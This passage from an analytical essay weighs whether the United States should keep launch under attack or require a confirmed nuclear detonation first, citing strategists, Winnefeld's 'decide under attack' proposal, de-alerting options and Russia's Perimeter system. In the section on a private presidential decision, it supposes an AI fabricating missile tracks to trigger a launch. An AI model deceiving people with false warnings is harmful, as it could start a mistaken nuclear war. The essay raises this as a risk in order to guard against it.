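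They go further and argue that the United States would lose almost nothing by waiting. By their count, 300 of the 400 silo-based warheads would be needed to hit Russian nuclear forces, leaving 100 for other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, the forces Russia had already used would no longer be worth hitting, and 102 American silo missiles would remain for the other targets. This comparison holds only if Russia has fired everything. In the smallest attack, Russia would use only 400 warheads, and American planners would still want to hit many of the rest.

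In the War on the Rocks article *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, Adam Lowther and Derek Williams responded that if American missiles stayed in their silos, Russia could strike, inspect the damage by satellite and strike again at the surviving missiles. This is a good objection to waiting out a whole attack, but a weaker one to RLOAD, since the surviving missiles would launch soon after the first explosion.

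They also warned that Russia could use non-nuclear missiles against command centres, bombers on the ground and submarines in port. RLOAD would not permit nuclear retaliation for those strikes alone, so the strikes might weaken American forces before the nuclear attack began. Missile submarines at sea would be much harder to find. Lowther and Williams think better sensors and underwater drones are making these submarines less safe, while Montoya and Kemp see no evidence that they are becoming vulnerable.

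Von Hippel notes that, according to a Soviet official's archive, Soviet ICBMs were still not accurate enough in 1991 to threaten the silos in the way American planners had feared in the 1970s. Such a threat might emerge in the future, but Montoya and Kemp point out that the United States could then bring back launch under attack.

### Leaders, communications and deterrence

An attack could also kill the president or cut the links to the forces before anyone confirmed an explosion. Under RLOAD, the president would already have given a conditional order, so the crews would not need another. Phillips was less sure about high-altitude explosions that sent an electromagnetic pulse through equipment over a wide area. He thought missiles would still launch, but admitted that possible damage to satellites "may be a weak point in my position".

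He and Starr argued that an attacker could not count on preventing retaliation. They thought that fewer than 100 warheads, less than 5 per cent of the 2,000 then ready to launch, would cause unacceptable damage. The 102 silo missiles that survive in Montoya and Kemp's worst case would be enough, even without submarines, if someone could still order their launch.

That condition may be harder to meet than one would expect from the missile numbers. Blair, Sleight and Foley (2018), in *The End of Nuclear Warfighting*, support waiting but describe the American command networks as vulnerable, with some parts still using 1950s technology. They would make strengthening those networks the first priority, and would have the president use the warning time to escape instead of deciding whether to launch. The president would have only about ten minutes to leave the White House safely, and could not easily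 take part in a secure conference on the way to a helicopter.

The remaining objection is that waiting would weaken deterrence. Lowther and Williams argue that President Putin is less likely to attack if he does not know whether the silos will be empty. Montoya and Kemp reply that the United States would retaliate for a real attack anyway, so launch under attack makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false. Their reply is somewhat oversimplified, because an attacker might hope that a first strike would prevent retaliation. Phillips conceded that RLOAD might give up "a tiny element of deterrence", but thought the reduced risk of accidental war was worth far more.

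McDonnell criticises the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review for treating a surprise attack as a serious danger without weighing it against the risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose the two would be equally bad, that keeping the option to launch under attack adds a one-in-1,000 annual risk of a mistaken launch, and that the annual risk of a surprise attack without the option is one in 10,000. The option would then do more harm than good even if it deterred every surprise attack. With the two figures reversed, it would be worth keeping if it deterred more than a tenth of surprise attacks. Nobody knows the true figures, but advocates of either policy need at least a rough estimate of both.

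### From a promise to a physical delay

A president could adopt the idea of waiting in several ways, which differ mainly in how hard it would be to abandon under pressure.

| Variant | What changes | Could the president still launch on warning? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared policy | A public commitment | Yes | Other governments may not believe it |
| Private decision | The president's own intention | Yes | Advisers and plans may still favour speed |
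| New plans and exercises | What officers and leaders practise | Yes, but with less preparation | Old habits may return in a crisis |
| Delayed order | Retaliation starts hours later unless cancelled | Yes, as a separate option | May go ahead if communications fail |
| Technical delay | Missiles need a day or more to become ready | Not with those missiles | Silo missiles are easier to destroy |

In *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015), Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, proposed that the presidents of both countries jointly declare that they would give up launch on warning and stop practising it in nuclear exercises. He accepted that neither side could verify this at first, but pointed out that the two countries had also trusted an unverified agreement not to aim their missiles at each other. Technical measures could follow once relations improved. He thought both countries could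 wait because each had forces that would survive a first strike.

A private decision would be quicker and would leave an attacker uncertain, which is why Phillips and Starr saw no need for verification. But if the decision were secret, an AI might still fabricate missile tracks, which it would have little reason to do if it believed the president would wait for an explosion. The decision would also last only while the president who made it was in office.

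Requiring a confirmed detonation before launch would not change what the president's advisers had prepared for. George Lee Butler, the first commander of Strategic Command, said in a 1998 interview quoted by von Hippel that planners had "powerfully biased the president's decision process" towards launching before the first impact. The planners had to be able to destroy 80 per cent of an adversary's nuclear forces, and could not promise this if the president waited.

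Blair and colleagues would remove enemy nuclear forces from the plans' target list. They estimate that this would reduce the aim points from 905 to 445. The remaining targets, such as oil refineries and power stations, cannot launch anything, so there would be no military need to hit them within minutes.

Training matters because a leader may break an unfamiliar rule in a crisis. Von Hippel thinks an October 1977 exercise may be the only one that trained a president in launch-on-warning decisions. Nuño and Standley describe command exercises that usually escalate through a political crisis to an "inevitable exchange" of nuclear weapons. Exercises could instead include convincing false warnings, so that leaders and officers practise waiting past the predicted time of impact.

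Officers also need to know that careful checking will not end their careers. Von Hippel quotes Bruce Blair as saying that, in the two most frightening false warnings, warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm when the launch protocol allowed three, and that their superiors fired them.

A delayed order would let the president act during the alarm without making an irreversible decision. James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, calls this option "decide under attack" in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). Under his proposal, submarines, bombers and any surviving ICBMs would retaliate a few hours later. The president could cancel the order if the warning proved false, and the forces would carry it out if the president had died in a real attack. The president could still order an immediate launch if certain.

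Winnefeld considers the remaining risk tiny because a mistaken war would require a false warning and a presidential order, followed by either the loss of the whole command system or the death or incapacity of a president with no available successor. That reasoning works for accidents, but a deceiver could cause the false warning and then attack the command system, so those events would not be independent.

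If nobody can communicate after the order, Winnefeld's delayed retaliation goes ahead, whereas under RLOAD the missiles stay in their silos unless the crews receive evidence of an explosion. The two ideas could be combined so that forces carry out a delayed order only if they have confirmed nuclear detonations. A deceiver would then gain much less by cutting communications, but after a real attack the forces would depend on reliable detonation reports.

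A technical delay would give the strongest protection against a leader who broke the rule. Blair and colleagues suggest setting switches in the silos to block the launch circuits, so that the missiles could not fire until maintenance crews went back in. This change, along with similar ones to submarines, would delay a launch by 24 to 72 hours. They write that British missile submarines already operate with that much notice.

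Lowther and Williams oppose de-alerting but agree that it is the only way to demonstrate a commitment to give up launch under attack and to stop a president from ordering it. Their objection about repeated strikes is much stronger against de-alerting, since de-alerted missiles could not leave their silos after the first explosion. The Defense Department has also argued that in a crisis both countries might rush to make their missiles ready, and the faster one might be tempted to strike first. Blair and colleagues answer that neither side would gain by winning this race as long as the other had enough surviving weapons to retaliate. This seems right if both governments trust their submarines or mobile missiles to survive, but a government that doubted this would still have reason to hurry.

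### Russia's Perimeter system

Russia already has a backup command system that reportedly requires evidence of a nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders or cut them off from their forces. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes how it worked, drawing on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build it.

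A senior official would switch the system on in a crisis. It would then monitor seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it would check whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, authority to launch would pass to the people on duty in a protected bunker. According to Phillips, unarmed rockets would fly over the country and broadcast launch commands to the silos.

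Writers long described Perimeter as fully automatic, but The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* cites more recent reporting that people operate its central components and could receive launch authority in advance during a crisis. The public evidence is thin, and ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) reported that the programme was still so secret that Yarynich worried about the risk of discussing it.

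Two of Thompson's sources, including Yarynich, said that Perimeter was also meant to restrain Soviet leaders, according to a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. If leaders knew that retaliation would follow even if they were killed, they would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Winnefeld makes much the same argument for a delayed American order, but he would keep the president in control and avoid automation.

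If these accounts are right, false missile tracks alone could not trigger a launch through Perimeter. The system could launch missiles only if someone had switched it on, its sensors indicated a nuclear explosion, and the leaders were out of contact. But Perimeter is only a backup. While Russian leaders are alive and in contact with their forces, their published policy allows them to launch on warning data, so a deceiver could try to fool them instead.

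Perimeter is also more vulnerable to a real nuclear explosion being mistaken for an attack by another country. If a terrorist's bomb destroyed the centre of Moscow during a crisis, after someone had switched the system on, the sensors could correctly detect an explosion and the communication links to the leaders could be cut. Only the people in the bunker could then question whether another country had attacked.
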